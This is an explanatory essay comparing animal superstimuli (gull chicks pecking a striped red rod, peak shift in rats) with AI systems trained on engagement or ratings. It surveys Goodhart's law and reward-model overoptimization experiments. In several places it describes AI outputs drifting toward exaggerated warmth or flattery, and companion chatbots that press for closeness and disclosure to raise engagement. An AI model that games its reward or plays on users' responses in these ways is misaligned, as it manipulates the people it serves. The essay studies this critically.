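# Superstimuli and AI trained on engagement or approval: what the comparison predicts

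## What a superstimulus is and how the idea came to be applied to AI

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is an artificial signal that draws a stronger response than the natural signal for which the response evolved or was learned. The term comes from ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, where the usual example is a bird's response to an egg. A goose that sees an egg outside its nest will roll it back in, but according to a biology textbook from Macmillan, a soccer ball triggers this behaviour more strongly than a normal egg does. Natural selection has probably favoured geese that notice large eggs outside the nest. Because no egg was ever as large as a soccer ball, there was no selection against retrieving objects of that size.

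The goose is the receiver, meaning whoever or whatever responds to a signal. A receiver can also be a person scrolling through videos, a paid rater comparing two answers, or software that scores answers. Cues are the features of a signal that the receiver responds to, in this case size and roundness. A goose responds to big, round objects near its nest but has no way to check whether they contain its offspring. This response worked well enough when the only such objects were eggs.

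A superstimulus must have more of something to which an animal already responds, not just be strange. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends spent years offering fake eggs to gulls, and the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* reports that they left flat ones where they lay, cared little for square ones, and did all they could to retrieve big rounded ones. All of these objects were new to the gulls, but only the big rounded eggs met that condition.

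### From plaster eggs to television

The idea goes back to Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Karl von Frisch. The Nobel Prize's page *Nikolaas Tinbergen* credits all three with pioneering work in ethology. Lorenz and Tinbergen started from the observation that animals ignore most of what they can see. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) reviewed the experiments. Male sticklebacks, small fish whose bellies turn red in the breeding season, attacked crude models with red undersides far more intensely than lifelike models without the red. Robins holding a territory attacked a bare tuft of red feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin whose breast was still brown. Tinbergen called the few features that trigger a response "sign stimuli". Lorenz used the word "releaser"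 for a body part or movement that exists only to send out sign stimuli.

Because the response depends on so few cues, an experimenter can reproduce them in a model and exaggerate them beyond what any real animal has. Deirdre Barrett's *Supernormal Stimuli*, a magazine summary of her 2010 book of the same name, describes Tinbergen's experiments of this kind. A male fritillary butterfly showed more sexual interest in a rotating cylinder with brown stripes than in a live female. Birds that lay small, pale blue, grey-speckled eggs preferred to sit on giant bright blue plaster ones with black polka dots. Rorotoko's *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), a web feature on the book, adds that the plaster eggs were so big that the birds kept sliding off and hopping back on. One leading explanation for why exaggerated cues produce a stronger response, called peak shift, traces it to the way animals learn to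 tell similar things apart.

Tinbergen set a limit on this idea that later writers mostly left out. He wrote that sign stimuli govern innate behaviour, while learned reactions depend on a much more complicated situation. A person's response to a chatbot's compliment is surely learned in large part. Extending the idea from birds to people who read chatbot replies therefore requires some argument that learned responses can be exaggerated too, and the ethologists' experiments on instinct do not provide one.

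Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, applied the idea to a wide range of human behavior. She argues in her book that human instincts for food, sex and territory took shape on the savannah some 10,000 years ago and that evolution has not kept up with what people have built since. While animals encounter supernormal stimuli mostly in experiments, people make their own. Barrett's examples include sugary drinks, French fries, huge-eyed stuffed toys, pornography, television and diatribes about menacing enemies. She counts such stimuli among the driving forces behind obesity, video game addiction and the last century's wars. Her remedy is self-control, since people can use reason to resist a supernormal stimulus, unlike a bird sitting on a plaster egg.

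Barrett's food examples are fairly close to the goose example, since sugar and fat are identifiable cues and a manufacturer can increase the amount. War is much less similar, and Barrett extends the concept to it by analogy, without anything like the stickleback tests, in which the experimenter changes the colour of the belly and watches whether the attacks change with it. An account that covers everything from French fries to the World Wars can't easily rule anything out, and the same problem arises when people apply the term to software.

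### Yudkowsky's essay

The version of the idea that reached people who worry about AI came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), published three years before Barrett's book. He made one claim about the people who receive superstimuli and one about those who supply them.

Yudkowsky's example is a candy bar, which holds more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything a hunter-gatherer could have found, and so matches human taste buds better than any of the foods on which they evolved. Tastiness used to track healthiness, but the candy bar breaks that link because it is "a point in tastespace that wasn't in the training dataset". The vocabulary comes from machine learning. Evolution is the training process, the ancestral diet is the data, and the sense of taste is the trained model, which responds strongly to an input far outside that data.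 There is pressure to make candy bars tasty but no matching pressure to make them healthy, because people can't taste healthfulness.

Yudkowsky argues that a market will supply the most engaging product that can be sold. His main example is video games, and he opens with players who died after playing for days without rest. He considers the objection that a games company wants customers who keep their jobs and can pay the subscription, so the most profitable game should not be addictive enough to ruin them. He answers that companies also compete for customers. In his hypothetical figures, a company that makes its game 5% more addictive might take 50% of a rival's customers, so each company has a reason to go a little further than the last. He uses the candy bar to show that this incentive continues after the customer starts to suffer.

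The best objection readers made to the essay's market claim still holds. One commenter found certain games far more addictive than most people do, and so had never bought *World of Warcraft*. If enough people behave this way, a game that is too addictive loses sales. Another commenter reported that in economists' models of temptation, giving people ways to control themselves repeatedly proves sufficient, unless they underestimate how weak their self-control is. The objection's force therefore depends largely on whether people recognise the temptation in advance. They can easily recognise a shelf of candy bars as a temptation, but it is much less clear that they recognise an agreeable answer to a question as one.

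Yudkowsky ended his essay with Simon Funk's novel *After Life*, an early depiction of a product that competes with human relationships by being easier to love. In the novel, humanity dies out because artificial children are cuter, sweeter and more fun to raise than real ones. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was an argument from fictional evidence.

### Guessing, testing, training

Nothing in the essay depends on machine learning. AI training adds a different way of finding superstimuli, and "industrialized" is a fair word for this as long as it is clear what has changed.

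The oldest way to make a superstimulus is to guess which cue to exaggerate. Tinbergen's students guessed that a parent bird would be keener to feed a dummy chick with a redder, wider beak, and confectioners guessed that people would like sweets with more sugar. Makers who work this way can only find cues that they think of and have the patience to try.

Then firms began to test variants on their users. In an A/B test, a website shows one version of a page to some visitors and another to the rest, and keeps whichever version holds people longer. A designer still writes each variant, but no longer needs to understand why it works. The 2018 blog post *The age of superstimuli* describes social media sites whose every small detail has been tested this way, and predicts that banning addictive algorithms will be far harder than banning addictive substances has been.

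With a learning system, the designer no longer writes the variants either. The system produces or selects outputs, records how people respond, and adjusts itself so that outputs like the successful ones become more common. It can do this over millions of responses, and unlike a plaster egg, it can fit different outputs to different people. If warmth raises the score, training will tend to make the outputs warmer, even if nobody at the company has noticed that users respond to warmth.

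What such a system finds depends on the score. Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, messages sent or return visits, and is measured without asking the user anything.

Approval is a person's explicit judgement, such as a thumbs-up, a rating or a choice between two answers. It can diverge from engagement, as when someone watches an infuriating video to the end and then gives it one star.

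Engagement and approval are usually proxies, which are measured quantities that someone optimizes in place of what they actually want. For example, a company might want users to be glad they visited, but count return visits because its logs don't record whether they were glad.

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use a limited set of human choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. They then use its predictions to train the system that people will talk to. The reward model is itself a receiver, and it may respond to cues that its human raters never cared about.

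According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimize it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in the 1970s about targets in monetary policy. When teachers teach to the test, for example, marks rise more than understanding does.

### Feeds, assistants and companions

Three kinds of system learn from these signals. A feed ranks posts or videos other people have made, and learns mostly from clicks and watch time. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, writes its own answers, and its developers train it largely on ratings and comparisons, often through a reward model. A companion chatbot also writes its own messages, but its developers design it to sustain an emotionally meaningful relationship with the user.

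Companions are the least familiar of these products, but they are widely used. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, cites more than 660 million users for XiaoIce, 28 million active users for Character.AI and 2.5 million for Replika, along with a survey in which nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried a companion. He distinguishes companions from assistants because companions give empathetic rather than neutral replies, have no specific task, and are designed for long-term bonds. He adds that consumer companion apps typically make their money from engagement.

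A company can have an incentive to increase engagement without training its AI to do so. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found messages that assert closeness from the outset, prompt the user to disclose personal things, and express concern after an absence. A learning system could have arrived at all of these from user data, but a product manager could also have designed them. Such features show that someone wants engagement, but not whether the method was guessing, testing or training. The strength of the comparison with an automated search therefore depends on the evidence that a search took place.

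### Who uses the word, and for what

In *Irresistible by Design* (2025), the education scholar Punya Mishra calls chatbots perhaps the most sophisticated supernormal stimulus yet created, because they offer endless patience, perfect attentiveness and unconditional regard without the friction of a real relationship. He also says that they adapt to each user in real time to maximize engagement. That is a stronger claim, and he supports it mainly with press reports about Character.AI, including talk of a "magical data feedback loop" in which user engagement feeds back into the model. Any chatbot adapts to the current conversation, but whether a company also retrains its model on engagement has to be established separately for each company.

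Yudkowsky's essay is still the common reference on forums where people discuss AI risk, and posts from 2025 about language models link to it. The Alignment Forum's *Superstimuli* entry quotes the candy bar passage and refers readers to Goodhart's law. De Freitas has a similar idea, and uses the term "hyper attachment objects" for companions that draw unusually strong attachment.

Definitions of a superstimulus differ on whether it must be harmful. The encyclopedia entry *Supernormal Stimuli* (Barrett, 2016) defines it as a stimulus that elicits an instinctual reaction more strongly than the stimulus for which the instinct evolved. The Alignment Forum's definition adds that it must be detrimental to survival, reproduction or other high-level goals. Barrett's definition is better to work with because a stronger response may be bad for the receiver, harmless or welcome. If harm is part of the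 definition, calling a chatbot a superstimulus assumes that it harms users, when that should be tested by studying them.

The word "superstimulus" also appears in a different claim, that an AI itself could come to prefer superstimuli. In the claim about feeds, assistants and companions, it is people, or a reward model standing in for them, who respond to the superstimulus. Suppose instead that developers train a system to value helpful conversations with people. Given a free choice, the system might prefer artificial conversations that satisfy the values it actually learned more fully than any living person could, much as people prefer a candy bar to fruit. This is a hypothesis about the goals of future systems, so data on what users click or how raters vote would provide little evidence for or against it.

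Goodhart's law poses a difficulty for that claim because it already implies that a system trained on clicks may produce things people click on and later regret. A proxy can also fail without a superstimulus. For example, a video site that trains on watch time might end up favouring long videos that keep playing after viewers fall asleep, even though nobody responded strongly to them. To be more than a vivid name for proxy failure, "superstimulus" needs to be a theory with predictions of its own. It should specify beforehand which features of the output will grow, namely the cues people already respond to, and predict that people will choose the exaggerated version even when the ordinary one is easily available.

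## Why an exaggerated signal can beat the natural one

A theory of superstimuli has to explain why an animal would respond more strongly to something it has never met than to the thing its response is for. Most changes to a natural signal weaken the response, so a chick that recognises its parent by the beak should lose interest as the beak looks less like a beak. Young gulls are the best-known exception.

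### The red rod

An adult herring gull has a yellow beak with a red spot on the lower half. A newly hatched chick pecks at the spot, and the parent brings up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck published experiments in which they showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. A head with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin, pointed red rod with three white bands painted round it near the tip, which hardly resembled a head.

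Tinbergen also tested the colour of the spot, but the record of that work is less consistent than textbooks suggest. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate received the field notes, data sheets and models Tinbergen left behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. The data sheets did not match what Tinbergen had published. In a 2009 essay, ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's successive accounts moved further from the data, until they differed considerably from the original study on when and how he had done the experiment and on its results.

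In Tinbergen's original data, published in Dutch in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. He later blamed a flaw in his method, because he had shown the chicks the red-spotted model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures to allow for this. His later accounts describe an experiment he never ran, in which every model appeared equally often.

In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) first repeated the experiment as Tinbergen had actually done it, with replicas of his models, and red again failed to come first. When they then showed all the models equally often, red came first and the other models kept the same order. In the first version, the chicks had lost more interest in the red model than in the others because they had seen it more often.

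Tinbergen's correction was a good guess, but he was wrong to let it pass for an observation. The replication also found that how well a cue works depends partly on how often the receiver has already seen it, which matters for any claim about superstimuli. Extra showings were enough to remove the best colour's lead.

### What the chicks were responding to

The spot-colour experiment tested an ordinary cue, so confirming its result is not evidence for the red-rod result. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested the rod on a related species on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. One test used 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. They pecked at the rod about 21.7 times in 30 seconds and at a flat card model of an adult's head about 17.1 times. The card head was a fair substitute for a parent, since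 chicks in another experiment pecked at card heads about as often as at real ones.

She then tested the four features that distinguish the rod from a gull's beak. The rod is longer, thinner, red all over and striped. In one experiment she gave a card head only one of these features at a time, and in another she gave it all but one. Each experiment used 22 chicks, and the figures are average pecks in 30 seconds.

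| Feature of the rod | Head with only this feature | Head with every feature except this one |
|---|---|---|
| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Red colour | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *For comparison: ordinary head* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *For comparison: the rod itself* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

Most of the effect comes from the rod's white stripes. Adding them to an ordinary head closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the head and the rod. A long, thin, red beak without stripes did worse than an ordinary head. The usual description of the rod as a beak with every feature exaggerated fits these results poorly, because length and thinness by themselves did almost nothing and the parents' beaks have no white stripes to exaggerate.

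In the second experiment, shown in the bottom two rows of the table, the ordinary head did nearly as well as the rod, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ross-Smith suggests that the chicks were pecking more at everything because nearly every model in that experiment was highly attractive. Her rod clearly beat the ordinary head in two of the three tests, so the effect is real but less dependable than you would expect from its fame.

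The effect also has a limit. When she offered 54 chicks rods of seven thicknesses, from 1 to 12 millimetres, pecking rose from 13.3 at the thinnest to about 18.6 at 3 and 4.5 millimetres, then fell to 15.7 at the thickest. When the models had three stripes, most chicks preferred 2-millimetre stripes to 1-millimetre ones, and 3-millimetre stripes to 6-millimetre ones. Covering the whole length in stripes was not reliably more effective than using three.

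Researchers have not settled why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest first sees the beak from below, which makes the spot look long and thin. Ross-Smith made a model of that view, but chicks liked it no better than the view from the side. Chicks of some other gull species also show supernormal pecking even though their parents have no spot, so the angle from which chicks see the spot can't be the general explanation. Ross-Smith found more support for the idea that the rod resembles food. Gull parents feed very young chicks largely on soft food such as worms and small fish, which can be long, reddish and ringed, and the chicks she tested chose food that shared the rod's stripes, colour and thinness. Earlier researchers had noticed that chicks call out at model heads but are fairly quiet while they peck at rods, as if they took the head for a parent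 and the rod for food. However, Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is just an accident of the chick's nervous system.

If the food explanation is right, the rod may be a good or exaggerated imitation of a worm that happens to draw the same movement as a beak does, rather than an exaggerated beak. Calling something a superstimulus means naming the natural signal it outdoes. That signal is hard to identify even when studying a day-old chick with one conspicuous behavior, and it will be no easier to identify when studying a person who spends an evening talking to a chatbot.

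### Peak shift

Ethologists mostly studied responses that animals are born with. Experimental psychologists found a very similar effect in learned responses and could explain it better because they controlled what the animal had learned.

Suppose an experimenter rewards a rat for responding to a 1,000-hertz tone but not a 950-hertz one. Once the rat has learned to tell them apart, the experimenter plays a range of tones, and the rat responds most to one of around 1,010 hertz, for which it has never been rewarded. In this effect, called peak shift, a receiver that has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from a similar unrewarded one responds most to a stimulus beyond the rewarded one, in the direction away from the unrewarded one.

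*Peak shift, prototypicality and aesthetic preference* (1999), a commentary on a theory of art, uses the example of the tones and gives the conventional explanation. Learning spreads to similar stimuli. A rat that has learned to respond at 1,000 hertz will respond a bit less at 990 and less again at 980, so its tendency to respond peaks at the rewarded tone and falls off on either side. Its tendency to hold back peaks in the same way at the unrewarded tone. The rat's response to any tone is the first tendency minus the second. At the rewarded tone, the tendency to respond is strongest, but the rat still has some tendency to hold back. At a tone slightly further from the unrewarded one, the tendency to respond is barely weaker and the tendency to hold back has dropped by more, so the rat responds more strongly than it does to the rewarded tone.

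A made-up example with round numbers shows how large the effect can be. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 on some scale and the unrewarded one at −1. Give both tendencies the same bell shape and make the tendency to hold back half as strong. The response R to a stimulus at position x is then

R(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5 exp(−(x + 1)²/2)

At the rewarded stimulus, x = 0, the first term is 1 and the second is about 0.30, so the response is about 0.70. The response peaks where the slope of R is zero, which requires x = 0.5(x + 1) exp(−x − 0.5). This gives x ≈ 0.29, where the response is about 0.74. The response then falls back to about 0.70 at x = 0.6, 0.54 at x = 1, and 0.13 at x = 2.

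On this account, the animal prefers a moderately exaggerated stimulus that it was never trained on, but only slightly. The best exaggeration does about 6% better than the original, and any exaggeration beyond 0.6 does worse than the original.

The two stimuli also have to be similar. If the unrewarded stimulus in the example moves from −1 to −3, the peak shifts by less than 0.02, too little to notice in practice. In the commentary's version, a rat that had learned to tell 1,000 hertz from 500 would show no peak shift. A person would likewise need to have learned a fine distinction, such as between a sincere compliment and a slightly grudging one. Liking compliments and disliking insults wouldn't be enough to produce peak shift.

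Subtracting one hill from the other correctly predicts where the peak lies but underestimates how strongly the animal will respond there. In the example, the predicted response to the rewarded stimulus is 1 before the animal learns about the other stimulus, and afterwards even the best stimulus reaches only 0.74. Real animals respond more vigorously to the shifted peak than they did to the original stimulus before the second stage of training. The commentary mentions one proposed reason, which is that the brain tends to keep the total activity in a layer of cortex constant.

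Peak shift shows that learned responses can have superstimuli too, something the ethologists' experiments could not establish. A rat has no instinct about a tone of 1,000 hertz, yet training produces a preference for an exaggerated version of it. The idea of a superstimulus can apply to people reading text only if it covers learned responses.

### When more keeps being better

Peak shift alone would produce only fairly mild superstimuli. It doesn't obviously explain why a bird would try to sit on an egg too big to sit on. To explain that, we have to consider the kind of change the exaggeration involves.

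*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed data from ethology and psychology on how animals respond to unfamiliar stimuli and found two main patterns. Along a rearrangement dimension, the stimulus changes but the total amount of stimulation stays about the same. For example, changing a light's colour but not its brightness activates different receptors in the eye without much changing the total. The response peaks close to the familiar stimulus, and the peak is not much higher than the response to the familiar stimulus itself. Along an intensity dimension, the amount of stimulation changes, as when a sound gets louder. The response often keeps rising with intensity, and some unfamiliar stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than any familiar one.

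They found these patterns in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans, largely regardless of whether the animal had learned or inherited the response. They also found no difference in principle between what psychologists called peak shift and what ethologists called supernormal stimulation.

Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, offer a simple model of why intensity is special. Theories of generalization usually assume that an animal responds to a new stimulus according to how similar it is to a familiar one. But nothing is more similar to the familiar stimulus than the familiar stimulus itself, so on this assumption every change should weaken the response. They replace similarity with overlap. Describe each stimulus by how active it makes each receptor cell, on a scale from 0 to 1. To get the overlap of two stimuli, multiply their activities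 cell by cell and add up the results:

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Suppose a familiar sound activates three receptors at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. Its overlap with itself is 0.04 + 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.72. A louder version that activates them at 0.25, 1 and 0.25 has a larger overlap with the familiar sound, 0.90. A sound of a different pitch that activates them at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 produces the same total activity as the familiar sound, but mostly in a different receptor, so its overlap is only 0.42. An animal that responds according to overlap will prefer the louder sound to the familiar one, and the familiar one to the sound of a different pitch.

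With a rewarded stimulus s⁺ and an unrewarded one s⁻, the model ranks any new stimulus s by the difference between its two overlaps:

d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

The value of d rises by the same amount with each equal step along a straight line from the unrewarded stimulus to the rewarded one and beyond, until the receptors reach the limits of their range. Changing loudness or brightness moves a stimulus along such a line, so the response should keep rising past the rewarded stimulus, in the direction away from the unrewarded one.

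That direction can be towards less of something as well as more. In an experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist cite, researchers trained rats with two noises, one of 78 decibels and one of 87. Responding rose with loudness when they rewarded the louder noise, and rose as the noise got quieter when they rewarded the quieter one. Male grayling butterflies likewise chased dummy females more the darker the dummies were. The direction a receiver prefers depends on what it had to tell apart.

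The model is simplified in assuming that only two past stimuli matter, since a real animal has met many. Gulls choosing between grey dummy eggs consistently took the lighter one, but they did not reliably prefer pure white to darker shades.

Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, call a preference "open-ended" if it doesn't decline within the interval considered, so the label depends on the range tested as well as on the animal. If Ross-Smith had stopped at rods of 4.5 millimetres, she would have had no evidence that a thicker one could do worse. Similarly, a finding that people like each increase in some quality of a product supports the superstimulus account only within the range tested, and someone still has to test a higher level. This is why the trial that varied the dose of warmth in a chatbot, discussed under companion chatbots, is more informative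 than a simple comparison of warm with cold.

Ross-Smith reports the view that peak shift differs from supernormality because it can only exaggerate a feature that already exists, while supernormal responses can also favour something new. For example, female least auklets, which are small seabirds, prefer males with crests like those of two related species, although males of their own species have none. The white stripes on the rod may be a similar case. She also cites ten Cate and Rowe (2007) for the idea that the two phenomena lie on a continuum and differ in how much they depend on experience.

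Both sides expect a biased response, so the dispute matters mainly for predicting which biases will appear. If an animal can have a hidden liking for something that neither it nor its ancestors ever saw, researchers can't discover that liking by studying the animal's history and have to show it things to see how it responds.

### Why the bias persists

An animal that wastes effort on fakes should leave fewer offspring than one that doesn't, so why hasn't evolution removed the bias? Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, argued that exaggerated responses survive where selection never acted against over-responding. The goose and the soccer ball fit this well, because geese that wasted effort on pebbles presumably left fewer offspring, while responding to oversized eggs never had that effect.

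The argument has the same form as peak shift, with natural selection in place of training. Geese did better to ignore some objects that differed from a real egg in one direction, and they encountered none that differed in the opposite direction. Selection penalized only responses in the first direction, so the goose's response shifted away from it.

If a bias persists because exaggeration has never harmed the receiver, it should weaken once exaggeration does cause harm. Common cuckoos provide a natural test because they lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the hosts lose a great deal by feeding the chick. The chick has a large, colourful mouth and an intense begging call, which Ross-Smith gives as a natural example of a superstimulus, though not all the evidence agrees.

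*Parasites and supernormal manipulation* (Holen, Sætre and colleagues, 2001) models this as a game between parasite and host. A parasite may get more food by signalling more strongly than the host's own young, but an exaggerated signal also makes the parasite easier to detect. In the model, the parasite has to keep its signal under a threshold, or else hosts that reject strong signallers do better than hosts that accept everyone, and spread. The threshold is higher when parasites are rare, because a suspicious host then gains little and risks turning away its own young.

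Cuckoo chicks' begging calls supposedly outdo those of a host's own chicks, but in one recent experiment they reduced parental feeding. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that researchers played the calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, and expected the parents to bring more food. Males brought less. Females also brought less, but only when the calls came from cuckoo chicks that a more usual host had raised. The experiment didn't test Holen's threshold, which would require varying the exaggeration to find where the swallows stopped tolerating it.

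Exaggeration doesn't have to harm the receiver. Male bowerbirds attract females by building elaborate structures, which they often decorate with objects in the colours of the birds' food. The females' liking for these colours may have begun with foraging. Ross-Smith points out that once males compete to satisfy this preference, it may help a female learn about a male from the quality of what he built. Parent gulls have a reason not to exaggerate, because a beak that drew too much pecking would tire the chick and distract it from the food. How these models apply to a company and its users depends on whether the company is more like the parent gull, which needs its chick to survive, or the cuckoo, which can do without the host's brood.

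### Letting an algorithm look for the signal

In all these cases, either an experimenter guessed what to exaggerate or the exaggeration evolved. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding Principles and Neuronal Preferences* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) instead used an algorithm to choose what to exaggerate, with a single brain cell as the receiver.

Researchers recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys while the animals looked at images drawn by a generative network, a program that turns a list of numbers into a picture. They measured how strongly a neuron fired at each image. A second program kept the lists that had produced the strongest responses, mixed and altered them, and passed them back to the network to draw the next batch. After many rounds, the pictures were strange, with fragments that resembled faces or other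 familiar things, and they often made the neuron fire more strongly than photographs of the real world did.

The search didn't require anyone to know what the neuron responded to. It needed only a score and a way to make new variants, and a system that learns from clicks or ratings needs only the same two things. The experiment is therefore the closest laboratory parallel to the process that worries people about AI, and it is good evidence that such a search can work.

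The neuron's response is weaker evidence about behaviour. A neuron can fire strongly at a picture without the animal wanting to see it, and the monkey did not get to choose between the strange pictures and ordinary ones. A bird that abandons its own egg for a plaster one has made a choice, which other parts of its brain could have prevented.

### From birds to people

Evidence on people is thinner than the popular books suggest. Ghirlanda and Enquist include humans among the species that generalize in the ways they describe, and Ross-Smith cites 2006 work by Costa and Corazza on human preferences for exaggerated physical features. A preference for faces with somewhat exaggerated features is fairly mild and well within what peak shift would produce. It gives little support to Barrett's much broader claims about obesity and war.

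The theory's history makes it harder to extend from animals to people. Lorenz and Tinbergen's idea of the superstimulus was part of a larger theory of instinct. They thought that a sign stimulus activated an innate releasing mechanism in an animal's nervous system, as a key opens a lock, and that a fixed action pattern then ran to completion. Ethologists have since given up most of this theory, but writers on human superstimuli often still use it to explain people's behavior.

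Sugary and fatty food, the usual human example of a superstimulus, may not be one. People certainly overeat it, but they may do so because the mechanisms that control appetite fail to stop them, rather than because they prefer whatever is sweetest or fattest. A choice test could distinguish these explanations. If a candy bar's sweetness is a superstimulus, people should choose it over a less sweet one when offered both. If appetite control is failing, they might have no such preference and simply keep eating whichever bar they started. Yudkowsky's essay uses the candy bar to illustrate both explanations, so the example can't be evidence for either without more work.

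Culture also makes it harder to define an exaggerated signal for people. Goose eggs stay about the same size from one generation to the next, so "larger than any familiar egg" has a definite meaning. What is familiar to a person changes within a lifetime, partly because other people keep making new things. The same sweetened drink might be ordinary to someone who grew up with such drinks and exaggerated to someone who didn't. A bird may come to ignore a dummy egg but can't tell its colony about it, whereas people warn each other about temptations and make rules against them. People also acquire tastes for things that put them off at first. Lorenz allowed that people design signals for learned perception, such as the colours of flags.

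These objections seriously weaken one common argument, that some modern product must be a superstimulus given the conditions of the savannah. They weaken the experimental findings much less. Peak shift needs no releasing mechanism, only a receiver that has learned to tell two similar things apart. The rise in response along intensity dimensions occurs in both learned and inherited behaviour. Neither finding requires the receiver to be driven by instinct or to be harmed.

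Calling the candy bar a superstimulus on these terms requires more information than the popular version of the idea does. A researcher would have to name the cue, know what people had learned to prefer it to, offer them a bar with more of it beside an ordinary one, and keep adding sugar until they stopped choosing the sweeter bar.

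## What Goodhart's law predicts and what the superstimulus account adds

Goodhart's law applies to any system trained on clicks or ratings, whether or not its users respond to exaggerated stimuli the way some animals do. The superstimulus account is worth adding only if it predicts something the law doesn't, so this section starts with the law's predictions.

### How a proxy comes apart from its goal

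Goodhart's law refers to several different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial kinds.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the metric M equals the goal G plus random error. Choosing the outputs with the highest M then also favors those whose errors happened to raise their scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, because every inexact metric has some error. It causes disappointment more than harm, since in their simple model a higher M still means a higher G on average, though the gain is smaller than the metric suggests.

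Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the metric to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. This may happen because a developer fitted a straight line to a short stretch of a curve, or because the relationship itself changes at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating beyond the data, and adds that it is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sharp.

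In causal Goodhart, someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which does nothing for their learning. Likewise, an app that sends more notifications may get more return visits without becoming more useful.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people or systems with goals of their own. In the usual story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. People who make videos can exploit watch time in a similar way once they know it decides what a feed shows. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes a version in which nobody means any harm. Several systems each push some quantity by a safe amount, but together they push it past the point where it becomes harmful.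 For example, a game, a feed and a chatbot that each take an hour of someone's evening could together leave them short of sleep.

These categories are broad, and *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that any natural definition of Goodhart's law that includes the regressional kind would be very broad. This is a problem for using the law as a baseline, because if it covers every way a proxy can miss its goal, it will fit almost anything a trained system does.

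Goodhart's law doesn't always predict harm either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on how often the error, meaning the gap between metric and goal, takes extreme values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a harmless case. If the goal and the error are uncorrelated and normally distributed, and the goal's variance is twice the error's, the goal rises by about two-thirds of a unit for every unit of the metric, however high the metric goes. In another of their examples, extreme errors are much more common and tend to occur where the goal is low, so pushing the metric ever higher drives the goal down to its minimum. So knowing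 that a company trains on a proxy isn't enough to tell whether its users will be worse off.

### Over-optimization in the laboratory

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far training can push a reward model's score before results on the true goal get worse. Buying enough human judgements would have been far too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and they labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold model's score changed.

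They optimized by two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For both, they measured how far the outputs had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the change in gold score R followed these curves:

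best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

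Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Penalizing divergence from the original model made training stop sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

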